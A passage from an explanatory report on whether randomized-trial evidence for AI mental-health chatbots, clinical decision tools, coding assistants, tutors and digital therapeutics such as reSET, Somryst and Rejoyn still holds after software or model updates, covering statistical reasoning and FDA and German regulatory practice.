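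Using a treatment outside the trial is itself a change of setting. *Generalizing and Transporting Causal Inferences from Randomized Trials* (Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh, 2025) says that most methods assume that taking part in a trial has no effect of its own. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* treats this assumption as part of consistency, along with the absence of hidden versions of the treatment. The assumption is a strong one for an app, because patients who know that a researcher will call on Friday may keep using a chatbot they would otherwise have deleted.

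A new comparator raises a different problem, because the trial has no data on it. Suppose the company wants to know how its chatbot compares with a sham app. If another trial found that a sham app beats a waiting list by 2 points, subtracting that from the chatbot's 3-point advantage over a waiting list gives it a 1-point advantage over the sham app. This assumes that both effects would hold in the same population and that the two waiting lists were alike. The uncertainty also grows, because the estimate combines the errors of both trials. If the other trial also had 300 people and its scores varied as much, the 95% interval for the 1-point advantage runs from about −0.9 to 2.9.

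### Why an update is a different kind of change

In all these cases the chatbot itself stays the same. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, makes this explicit in its simplest question, which is what the same study would have found about the treatment in a different population. An update changes how the chatbot affects patients, while the clinic and the patients may be exactly as before, so reweighting by age or severity doesn't correct for the change.

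In a footnote, Pearl and Bareinboim describe predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from experiments with another as a special case of their theory. They credit Hernán and VanderWeele with studying that case in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), which is about treatments with many possible implementations, such as "prevention of obesity". To use the theory for such a prediction, researchers have to identify a step between the treatment and the outcome that they can measure under both versions, and have reason to think that everything after that step works the same way under both.

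### The case that the active ingredient is stable

The app company could argue that such a step exists. On this argument, patients recover from depression because something prompts them every day to plan a walk, question a gloomy thought or put a worry into words, not because of a particular set of weights. Any competent model can do that, and the company instructs each new model to do it in the system prompt. Pharmacies substitute generic tablets with different fillers for much the same reason, since the active ingredient is what matters. Some behavior also survives updates, as the preference for elite founders did in Facchini's audit.

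This is a good argument, but the theory requires that the update affect depression only through the active ingredient. If that ingredient is making weekly plans, researchers can take the trial's results for planners and non-planners and reweight them by the shares under the new version. If 60% of patients planned with the old version, and planners improved by 5 points more than they would have on the waiting list while the others gained nothing, the average effect is the trial's 3 points. If only 30% plan with the new version, the effect falls to 1.5 points, even though planning helps each planner as much as before. To learn how many patients plan with the new version, the company would have to observe real patients using it.

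Knowing the dose wouldn't be enough, because a comparison with a waiting list tests the whole package and can't show whether the planning or the old version's patient questioning caused the improvement. Also, nobody assigned patients to plan. Those who made plans may have been the ones already recovering, in which case a version that gets more people to plan won't help more people. Pearl and Bareinboim's criterion rules out the reweighting if some unmeasured factor, such as motivation, influences both planning and recovery, which is almost certainly the case for depression.

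The new version may also affect patients in some other way. ChatGPT-5's replies to a simulated delusional user became far safer within two months, and another update could equally make a chatbot more dangerous, even if patients kept using it to plan their walks.

### Reusing a trial when the outputs match

In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) compare models by their outputs, so they don't have to guess which part of a model produces the effect. They consider software that supports clinicians' decisions, such as an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a new model gives the same output as a model in an earlier trial, the trial shows what happened to such patients. If no model in the trial gave that output, Chen and Oberst fill in the best and worst possible outcomes, which makes their estimate a range.

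The width of the range depends on the update. If an update makes the alarm more selective, every patient who sets off the new alarm would also have set off the old one, and the trial's records cover the patients who don't set off the new one. If an update makes the alarm more sensitive, some patients who never set it off in the trial will now do so, and there is no evidence on how they would fare. Even when the old and new alarms give the same output, outcomes may differ, because clinicians pay more attention to an alarm that is seldom wrong. Chen and Oberst therefore also assume that, for any given output, better overall performance never makes outcomes worse.

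Better model performance doesn't guarantee better results overall. In one simulation, 48% of patients survive with a new model that predicts disease correctly 62.5% of the time, while 71% survive with another that is correct only 47.5% of the time. The more accurate model raises alarms mostly for obvious cases, which clinicians are already watching. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) adds the assumption that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. This can narrow the range of possible effects, but it works best when researchers eventually learn the right diagnosis for everyone in the trial. Trial data can refute such assumptions but can't prove them.

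Two versions of a chatbot almost never produce the same conversation, so for the depression trial the range would cover nearly every possible outcome. The researchers could sort replies into types, such as "suggests an activity", and treat replies of the same type as equal. But that again assumes treatment variation irrelevance, because differences within a type must not affect patients. The method works much better for the chatbot's simplest decision, which is whether to show a crisis line.

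### Which conclusions last

Later updates to the model do not change the finding that the March version helped the trial's patients more than waiting did, although someone may still discover an error in the trial.

The conclusion that a chatbot can relieve depression is nearly as durable. One sound trial is enough to establish it, and it remains true after the developer retires the model. But the trial doesn't show that other chatbots relieve depression, and a new one may help nobody. Some researchers try to learn more from a trial by testing the principle behind a product while the product changes.

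The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over than the existence of a benefit, because it depends on the version, the patients and the comparator. If the active ingredient is stable, it is reasonable to expect a carefully made successor to help, but not to assume that its effect will also be 3 points. Noninferiority tests, which compare a new version directly with the old one, address how much smaller an effect the company should tolerate.

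The conclusion that serious harm is rare has the weakest support even before an update. Suppose none of the 200 people offered the chatbot comes to serious harm because of it. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1.5%. The trial therefore can't exclude, with 95% confidence, any risk below that. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n when there are no events in n people. At a risk of 1.5%, 1,500 of 100,000 users would be seriously harmed. The company would need about 3,000 patients without a single case to bring the limit down to one in 1,000.

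In the trial with an update halfway through, only 100 people used the second version, so the upper limit on its rate of serious harm is 3%. The calculation also assumes that researchers notice every case and that patients' risks are independent, but a faulty update exposes all users to the same fault at once. For a version released after the trial, n is zero, so the rule gives no limit. Even if the average benefit carried over intact, the trial would contain no direct evidence about how often the new version causes serious harm.

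## What randomized trials of language models have tested and found

Researchers have run real trials much like the hypothetical trial of the depression chatbot. They have also tested language models that check clinicians' notes, help programmers and tutor students. Most of these trials tested one configuration once. In the few cases where researchers asked a similar question twice, other factors as well as the model could have caused any difference in the results.

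### Therabot and the people watching it

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019 to treat mental health conditions. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Participants had major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours using it.

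After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*. The estimated effect on depression is therefore 3.5 points. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by 51% in Therabot users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, and concerns about body image and weight had fallen by 19% in those at risk of eating disorders. These percentages are changes over time, not treatment effects, because the waiting-list group also improved, with depression scores falling 43% as much as the Therabot group's by week four. Therabot users improved more than the waiting-list group in all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks.

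Therabot's lead developer, Nicholas Jacobson, told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that the trial ran on Falcon and Llama 2, two open-weight models. The Dartmouth team had trained them further on therapy dialogues that its own experts developed. Jacobson said the team adopts new models as they come out but trains each on the same data, which makes their behavior "far more similar over time". He thinks the main change is in intellectual capacity.

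That is a better argument than the app company's claim of a stable active ingredient, because Dartmouth controls part of the training and not just the system prompt. But Jacobson gave no measurements of how similar the versions are. Since the weights are open, his team could still compare the trial's version with a successor if it kept a copy.

Research staff also monitored every message to and from Therabot in near real time, Jacobson told Hepburn. When a message suggested suicide or another serious risk, the app displayed a flashing crisis button and paged the team, who then contacted the participant. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Nobody knows what would have happened to those participants otherwise. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a team supervising it, and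 withdrawing the team would change the treatment even if the model's weights stayed the same.

At the trial's rate, staff would need to step in over safety about 14,000 times for every 100,000 users in a similar period. Jacobson said that later trials would rely more on software that classifies risk. Relying on software would make a larger service affordable, but it would make the first trial's safety record less relevant. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, said when the results came out that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health care. In August 2026 he was still testing Therabot at Dartmouth, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026).

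### Chatbots against a workbook and against ChatGPT

Heinz and colleagues recommended that future trials use an active control, a comparison treatment that may itself help. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) used one to test a different product, an app called Limbic Care. All 540 participants had raised depression or anxiety scores, and all received the same course of exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to question gloomy thoughts and change habits. The app delivered the course in conversation to 322 people, and the other 218 got it as a digital workbook.

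Over six weeks in June and July 2024, the app group opened its materials 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and spent 3.8 times as long on them, but depression and anxiety scores improved by similar amounts in both groups. McFadyen and colleagues designed the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 points on a 21-point anxiety scale, so it would probably have detected a large advantage for the app. They first planned a noninferiority trial but later chose to test for a difference in either direction. Finding no difference in such a test doesn't prove that the app and the workbook work equally well.

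Limbic Care's tie with the workbook doesn't show that it is worse than Therabot. The workbook may have helped people considerably, so an app that only ties with it could still beat a waiting list by several points. Anxiety fell further among participants who chose the app's guided sessions, but they weren't randomly assigned to them, so that result is only a reason to run another trial.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT, which anyone with a phone can use. In the three-week pilot with 147 adults, 44 used ChatMind, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. On the PHQ-9, a depression scale, ChatMind users improved by 0.47 standard deviations more than people with no chatbot, and ChatGPT users by 0.44. The two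 chatbots differed by only 0.19 points when compared directly. On a second depression scale, neither chatbot had a clear benefit.

The pilot was far too small to show that ChatGPT and ChatMind are equally good. The researchers calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect a very large effect, of 1.24 standard deviations, and recruited somewhat more to allow for dropouts. The groups also differed in use, with 62% of the ChatGPT group finishing all nine sessions compared with only 39% of the ChatMind group.

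The pilot also had a problem with model versions that recruiting more participants would not solve. On ChatGPT's free tier, participants began with GPT-4o and were switched automatically to the smaller GPT-4o-mini once they reached a message limit. People who wrote more therefore used the smaller model more, so grouping participants by model would undo the randomization. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, two months before the paper appeared.

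*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative AI. The meta-analysis estimated that depression improved by 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.41. A more cautious method gave a wider interval that included zero. The estimated improvement in anxiety, 0.14 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. If scores vary as they did in the depression chatbot's first trial, 0.21 standard deviations is about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9, well below Therabot's 3.5. Reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk.

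Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a larger benefit for depression, 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies, and almost none for anxiety. In both meta-analyses, chance would not explain roughly two thirds of the variation among the depression results. Some of that variation may come from differences in model quality, but the trials also differed in their patients, comparators and length. An average over such trials combines results from different products, as does the pooled result of a trial whose model was updated partway through.

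### Woebot with and without a language model

Woebot Health came closer to isolating what a language model adds. Its rules-based conversational program for mood and anxiety used prewritten replies, and the company built a second version in which a language model wrote some of the replies. Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 81 adults to the generative version and 79 to the rules-based one for two weeks in the autumn of 2023 (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*). Both versions had the same small set of exercises.

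Because both groups got a chatbot, the researchers could blind the participants. At the end, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rules-based group guessed their assignment correctly. If everyone chose between the two, about two thirds of each group guessed that they had talked to the generative version, so participants couldn't tell which one they had.

Participants were about equally satisfied with the two versions and formed similar bonds with them. Users reported that the generative version summed up their problems correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rules-based one. The generative group averaged 10.7 sessions and the rules-based group 12.7. Campellone and colleagues did not design the trial to detect differences statistically, and they didn't report whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved, so the trial doesn't show whether better summaries help people recover.

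Staff reviewed all 2,207 statements that the model generated and found none that gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis or broke another of the preset rules. However, one reply to a hungover user included the claim that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". By the rule of three, zero failures in 2,207 statements puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 740. This assumes that the statements are independent, which is not quite true because each user accounted for many of them. At about 27 statements per person, a rate of one in 740 would mean about 3,700 failures among 100,000 users in two weeks.

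Most of those statements came from text-davinci-003, and the ones in the gratitude journal came from text-curie-001. OpenAI shut down both models on its own service in January 2024, about two months after the trial ended, although Microsoft, which hosted them for Woebot, set its own retirement dates. The paper came out in May 2025, when text-davinci-003 was two and a half years old, which is a long delay even for a trial.

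A separate program screened what users typed for signs of danger before it reached the language model, and other checks vetted the replies. Woebot could in principle have put the same checks around a newer model. But the 2,207 acceptable statements are evidence about how the checks and the old models worked together, and a new model might make mistakes that the checks were not built to catch.

### A clinical assistant in Kenya

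Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training see most patients. Its AI Consult tool sends their notes to a language model, which checks them for mistakes. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that runs in the background and shows a green light for no concern, a yellow light with advice, or a red light with a warning that the clinician must read before continuing.

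*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version of the tool, AI Consult, at 15 Penda clinics. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o the tool used. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

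Penda kept changing the tool during the study's opening induction period in response to clinicians' feedback. Many of its design decisions concerned the threshold for a red alert, which the team set by rewriting the prompt. For instance, early testing had produced too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so the team made the tool more lenient. Each of these edits counts as an update, even though the model was still GPT-4o.

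After the induction period, Penda also began encouraging clinicians to use the tool, and the tool's effect grew. Nobody randomized the campaign's timing, so the growth could have come from the encouragement, the improved tool, practice, or all three. Korom and colleagues consider the model, the design and the rollout all essential. A clinic that installed the same software without the campaign might benefit less.

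The clinicians also changed. Among those with AI Consult, the share of visits whose first assessment came back red fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that the clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes. If so, a successor to AI Consult would start with clinicians whom the older version had already trained. It might look less effective, however good its model was, because there would be fewer errors left to prevent.

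Three of the same Penda researchers then joined a new team for a randomized trial whose primary outcome was patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the trial, which assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. ReachMD identifies the tool as AI Consult 2.0, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that it still used GPT-4o.

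Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while another had 24 control patients and 329 AI patients. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher, which is compatible with no effect and with a modest benefit. Failures were rare, occurring in only 196 of the 9,691 patients.

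With the tool, the odds that reviewers found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were again higher, at 1.74 times those without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. A panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. The panel judged the clinicians' decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified 72% of the time. A more accurate model would change little for patients if clinicians kept responding to its advice this way.

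The two studies of AI Consult agree where they measured similar things, although the headlines might suggest that it worked in the first and had stopped working by the second. Both found better records, and neither found a clear improvement in how patients fared. Korom and colleagues point out that Penda can easily substitute another model, because AI Consult relies on a general model with a detailed prompt. Another trial would have to test whether a newer model reduces treatment failures.

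### The same question with newer coding tools

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has come closest to repeating a trial with newer models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who knew their software projects well. They randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

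Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. People's impressions of a tool can be wrong about the direction of its effect as well as the size, which is a good reason to run trials.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a new experiment that METR started in August 2025 with current tools and a larger group of 57 developers. Developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered the data too unreliable to show by how much.

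The main problem was that programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, for an average saving of 25%. If she submits only the five tasks on which AI doesn't help, the experiment will find no saving. Randomization gives an unbiased estimate for the tasks submitted, but it can't correct for the tasks left out.

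METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some programmers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup therefore can't be used to measure progress in the models, even for the programmers who took part in both experiments. Both experiments also predate the agents programmers use now.

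Trials of chatbots may run into the same resistance. As more people with depression get used to talking to an AI, those willing to spend eight weeks on a waiting list without one will be increasingly unusual. Others will join and use ChatGPT anyway. Kuta and colleagues told their control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help. If a control group ignores such an instruction, a new version will look less effective than it is, and this problem would grow over the years even if the version being tested never changed.

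### Three trials of AI tutors

Three education trials from 2026 had results so different that their models alone are unlikely to explain them.

In Sierra Leone, teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained the most.

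*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning program, with an AI tutor built in. Students seldom used the tutor, and gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. If a tutor raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations among students who used it, but only one in ten did, the average gain across all students would be 0.026. A better model would help these schools only if it also led more students to use the tutor.

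In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, a study across 30 instructors at a US university, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. One possible reason is that students let the tutor do work they would otherwise have learned from. If so, a more capable model might increase the harm, and a teacher in the room might prevent it.

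These effect sizes aren't directly comparable either, because a standard deviation of math scores in Sierra Leone measures something different from a standard deviation of course grades at an American university. The average of the three would be close to zero and wouldn't match the effect at any of the schools.

### Differences that cannot be credited to the model

Because the trials differ in so many ways at once, several natural comparisons between them are unsafe.

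| Results | Tempting conclusion | What else differed or may have differed |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot beat a waiting list; Limbic Care tied with a workbook | Therabot runs on better models | The comparator, the staff supervision, and the participants' conditions |
| Penda's tool reduced errors in notes, then failed to reduce treatment failures clearly | The tool got worse | The outcome, the study design, and the clinicians' experience; both studies used GPT-4o |
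| METR's programmers were slower with AI, then apparently faster | Newer models made the difference | The tasks they submitted, their pay, and the way they used AI |
| A tutor raised scores in Sierra Leone; another lowered grades at a US university | Gemini is the better tutor | The teacher's role, the students' age, the outcome, and the lessons without AI |

Differences within a single trial are stronger evidence. Participants were randomly assigned to the generative or rules-based version of Woebot, so the versions themselves probably explain why the generative one summarized people's problems more accurately. But the generative version combined a model with prompts and filters, and the trial can't separate their effects. Similarly, in Kuta and colleagues' pilot, ChatMind and ChatGPT differed in their models, instructions and session structure.

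None of these trials randomly assigned people to an older or a newer release of a language model while holding everything else constant. That is the most important comparison for the app company, which wants to know whether its chatbot still works after the model developer's update.

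## How digital therapeutics carried trial evidence from one version to the next

Before therapy apps used language models, makers of digital therapeutics were already selling programs based on an earlier version's trial, as the app company would. Digital therapeutics are programs intended to treat a condition and offered on the strength of clinical evidence. Their makers had an easier task than the app company because people wrote the lessons in advance, so two versions could contain the same words. Pear Therapeutics, a Boston company, relied on this twice, and the FDA agreed both times.

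### reSET and the desktop program before it

In 2017 the FDA authorized reSET, a phone app that clinicians could prescribe to people in outpatient treatment for drug problems. It taught cognitive behavioral therapy in 61 short lessons, most followed by a quiz that repeated questions until the patient had answered each one correctly three times. The trial behind the authorization had tested a predecessor, the Therapeutic Education System, which patients used on a desktop computer, rather than the app itself.

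Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Internet-Delivered Treatment for Substance Abuse*, randomly assigned 252 people to their clinic's usual treatment, about four to six hours of therapy a week, and 255 to two hours less therapy a week plus the program. The FDA's decision summary, republished by the consulting firm Innolitics, estimates how many were abstinent in the last four of the trial's 12 weeks.

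| Patients | Abstinent with usual treatment | Abstinent with less therapy plus the program |
|---|---|---|
| All 507 | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| The 399 whose main drug was not an opioid | 17.6% | 40.3% |
| The 108 whose main drug was an opioid | 15.9% | 5.7% |

People who mainly used opioids did worse with the program than without it (p = 0.04). The subgroup was small, and the result could be due to chance, but the FDA excluded such patients from reSET's approved use. The trial evidence therefore carried over to reSET for only some of the kinds of people studied.

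Even for the version in the trial, the size of the benefit depended on the analysis. Campbell and colleagues estimated that the program made the odds of abstinence 1.62 times as high, while the FDA's summary gives 2.22. The FDA's analysis counted missing results as failures and allowed the program's effect to change over the weeks. The two confidence intervals overlap widely, so the estimates don't conflict, but they don't provide one exact figure to apply to a new version. A later *Correction* to the journal article explained that the researchers had counted any drinking as a failure, although the article said that only heavy drinking counted. Using the article's definition reclassified 1.8% of the half-weeks analyzed and left the treatment effect unchanged.

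The argument for applying these results to the phone app was that it had the same lessons. Participants had worked through 32 core modules and then chosen from 30 others, and the app had 31 core lessons, 30 supplemental ones and a user guide. After comparing content and format side by side, the FDA concluded that the app was "likely to provide similar benefit". That conclusion assumes that the outcome did not depend on the device or where people used it, the two things that differed.

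A phone probably works about as well as a desktop computer for reading a lesson. Where people use the program is a bigger concern, because most participants usually used it at their clinic, where staff might notice that someone was in trouble. The FDA looked at people who had used the program elsewhere and found that they too were abstinent more often than the control group (p = 0.003). This is reassuring, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests, because nobody randomly assigned participants to use the program at home, and those who used it there may have had more stable lives.

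Prizes may have mattered more than either. Participants using the program earned vouchers for finishing modules and for clean drug tests. Some vouchers carried only congratulations, while others bought prizes typically worth about $1 and, rarely, $80 to $100. The control group could not earn any, so the trial can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the prizes. A clinic prescribing reSET could set up its own rewards; otherwise, the app gave only virtual ones. The label warned that nobody had evaluated reSET without incentives like those in the trial. Comparing the two versions' lessons could not have revealed this difference, because the prizes were never part of the software.

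### Somryst and the SHUTi trials

Pear made a similar argument for Somryst, an app for chronic insomnia that the FDA cleared in March 2020. The argument relied on two trials of SHUTi, a program that ran in a web browser. In a summary republished by Innolitics (2020), Pear calls SHUTi an "equivalent" of Somryst but doesn't describe a side-by-side comparison like the one for reSET.

The clearance also involved a legal kind of equivalence. A company can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and Pear chose reSET. The insomnia app could not rely on reSET's addiction trial alone, because the FDA's rules for this type of app also require clinical data on the therapy as the app delivers it. Pear met that requirement with the two SHUTi trials, which both measured insomnia on a scale from 0 to 28.

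| | Australian trial (1,149 people) | University of Virginia trial (303 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Interactive health website with no sleep content | Online information about insomnia |
| SHUTi group's extra improvement at nine weeks (95% interval) | 5.8 points (5.1 to 6.5) | 4.9 points (3.8 to 6.0) |
| SHUTi group's extra improvement at one year | 3.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Share of SHUTi group with a score at nine weeks | 250 of 574 (44%) | 133 of 151 (88%) |
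| Share of control group with a score at nine weeks | 342 of 575 (59%) | 142 of 152 (93%) |

More than half of the SHUTi group in the Australian trial gave no score at nine weeks. Among participants who gave one, 63% of the SHUTi group and 14% of the control group had improved by roughly seven points or more. If everyone with a missing score had failed to improve that much, the shares would be 27% and 8%. The SHUTi group would still have done better, but the difference would shrink from 49 percentage points to 19.

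The Virginia trial makes the missing scores less worrying, because it lost few people and found nearly the same effect. SHUTi's benefit also held up fairly well across the two trials' different countries and comparators, which supports Somryst better than calling it "equivalent" does. But neither trial tested the move from a browser to a phone app, which could change how many lessons people skip.

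### How a sham app changes the result

Both SHUTi comparators gave the control group something to do online, which many app trials don't. A sham app resembles the real product more closely. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a sham should match the product in time spent, ease of use, sounds, images, game features and everything else except the therapeutic element. A company therefore has to decide which element is therapeutic before it can build a sham.

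Designing a control for a digital therapeutic is harder than making a placebo pill. In *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022) point out that the field took its definitions of control conditions from trials of drugs and physical devices, and that these definitions may not fit digital therapeutics. Most of them worked for Click Therapeutics, which makes digital therapeutics and so has a commercial interest in the choice of comparator, but the difficulty they describe is real.

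Otsuka, a drug company, tested an app called Rejoyn against a sham app in 386 adults who had major depression and were taking antidepressants. According to Otsuka's summary for the FDA (2024), Rejoyn combined memory exercises using emotional faces with short lessons based on cognitive behavioral therapy. The sham required the same time and attention but used shapes instead of faces and had no therapy lessons. The trial could therefore test the faces and lessons together but not separately.

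After six weeks, depression scores had fallen by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and 7.25 with the sham, on a scale from 0 to 60, according to Innolitics. This was the main analysis Otsuka had specified in advance, and it covered the 354 people who had completed at least one session and had a later depression score. The difference of 1.78 points narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, against a threshold of 0.049). When the researchers included all 386 participants, the difference was 2.12 points (p = 0.02). Including everyone is usually better practice, but Otsuka had committed to the first analysis as its main test, so the trial failed by the company's own standard. The FDA still cleared the app. The two estimates are close and together suggest a real but small benefit.

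People using the sham improved by 80% as much as people using Rejoyn. Some of that improvement probably came from attention, routine and the hope of getting better, but not all of it came from using the sham, since everyone was on medication and people often join a depression trial when they feel at their worst. If the trial had compared Rejoyn with a waiting list instead, the benefits of attention, routine and hope would have been counted as effects of the app. For example, if people on a waiting list had improved by 4 points, Rejoyn's advantage would have been 5 points, instead of the roughly 2 points it had over the sham.

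A waiting list can also keep people from improving. Someone who expects to get an app in three months may put off looking for a therapist, and may give gloomier answers on the questionnaire because they are disappointed.

*Efficacy of prescription-eligible digital health applications for depression and generalized anxiety disorder* argues that patients' expectations are inseparable from how psychological treatment works, so using a sham to control for them may hide a benefit that people would get in practice. That is a fair point for an insurer deciding whether to pay for an app. For a company updating its product, a sham comparison is more informative because it shows how much of the improvement depends on the content. If most of Therabot's 3.5-point lead over its waiting list came from daily attention and hope, a successor might keep most of that lead, but an app with no therapy in it might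 also achieve most of it.

### The quality of the trials behind prescription apps

Germany has the largest public collection of such trials. Since 2020, its statutory health insurers have had to pay for prescribed apps listed by the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices. Both the scheme and its apps are known as DiGA, a German abbreviation. *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany* (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 23 approval studies available in March 2024, which covered 21 apps.

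All 23 studies were randomized and reported a statistically significant benefit. But Sippli and colleagues rated 21 of them at high risk of bias in how they measured outcomes, and 15 at high risk of bias from missing data. In almost every study, patients rated their own symptoms or behavior. The control group typically got usual care and a place on a waiting list, so nearly all participants must have known whether they had the app.

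On average, 21.7% of people dropped out of the app groups and 11.8% out of the control groups. Suppose an app does nothing, and in each group half the people improve by 6 points and the other half don't improve. If only people who aren't improving drop out, at those rates, the remaining app users average 3.8 points of improvement and the remaining controls 3.4. The useless app would seem to help by about 0.14 standard deviations. That is too little to explain the medium and large effects that most of the studies reported, so average dropout looks like a smaller problem than the waiting lists. But some studies lost far more people. In a trial of an app for quitting smoking, 54% of the app group and 32% of the control group dropped out.

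The same imbalance appears outside Germany. In *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*, people assigned to a digital program were 1.13 to 2.66 times as likely as controls to drop out, depending on the disorder. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* suggests treating dropout as information about which patients an app suits. That could help a clinician choose an app, but it doesn't replace the missing scores.

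Eight of the 23 German studies measured nothing after the program ended. Most of the others followed people for six to 12 months from the start, but control groups on a waiting list got access to the app after five months on average, which limits what the follow-up can show. In the trial of somnio, an insomnia app, the controls got it after six weeks, so the 12-month follow-up had no untreated group for comparison.

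Evidence in the United States was weaker. *Studies Of Prescription Digital Therapeutics Often Lack Rigor And Inclusivity* (2023) examined 20 prescription products on the market in November 2022. Only two had a study that was randomized, blinded and otherwise rigorous. Of the 117 studies of these products, 38.5% were randomized and more than two thirds used no blinding, according to pharmaphorum's *Study finds trials of prescription DTx often lack ‘rigour’*. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Studies Supporting PDTs Often Short on Rigor, Inclusivity, Research Finds* (2023) reports that 40% of the products had no clinical study corresponding to their FDA authorization.

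These weaknesses matter for updates because a new version can inherit only what the old trial established. If comparison with a waiting list inflated the first result, the result for the new version will be inflated too, even with perfect evidence that the two versions are equivalent.

### How Germany treats a changed app

The earliest approval study for the German apps began in 2012, eight years before doctors could prescribe them, so the scheme needed a rule for software that changes after its trial. German law requires a company to notify the federal institute without delay when it makes a significant change to a listed app. The institute then has three months to decide whether to amend the listing or remove the app. Broadly, a change is significant if it could affect the app's safety, data protection or demonstrated health benefit, or the patients it is meant for. Companies must document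 smaller changes too.

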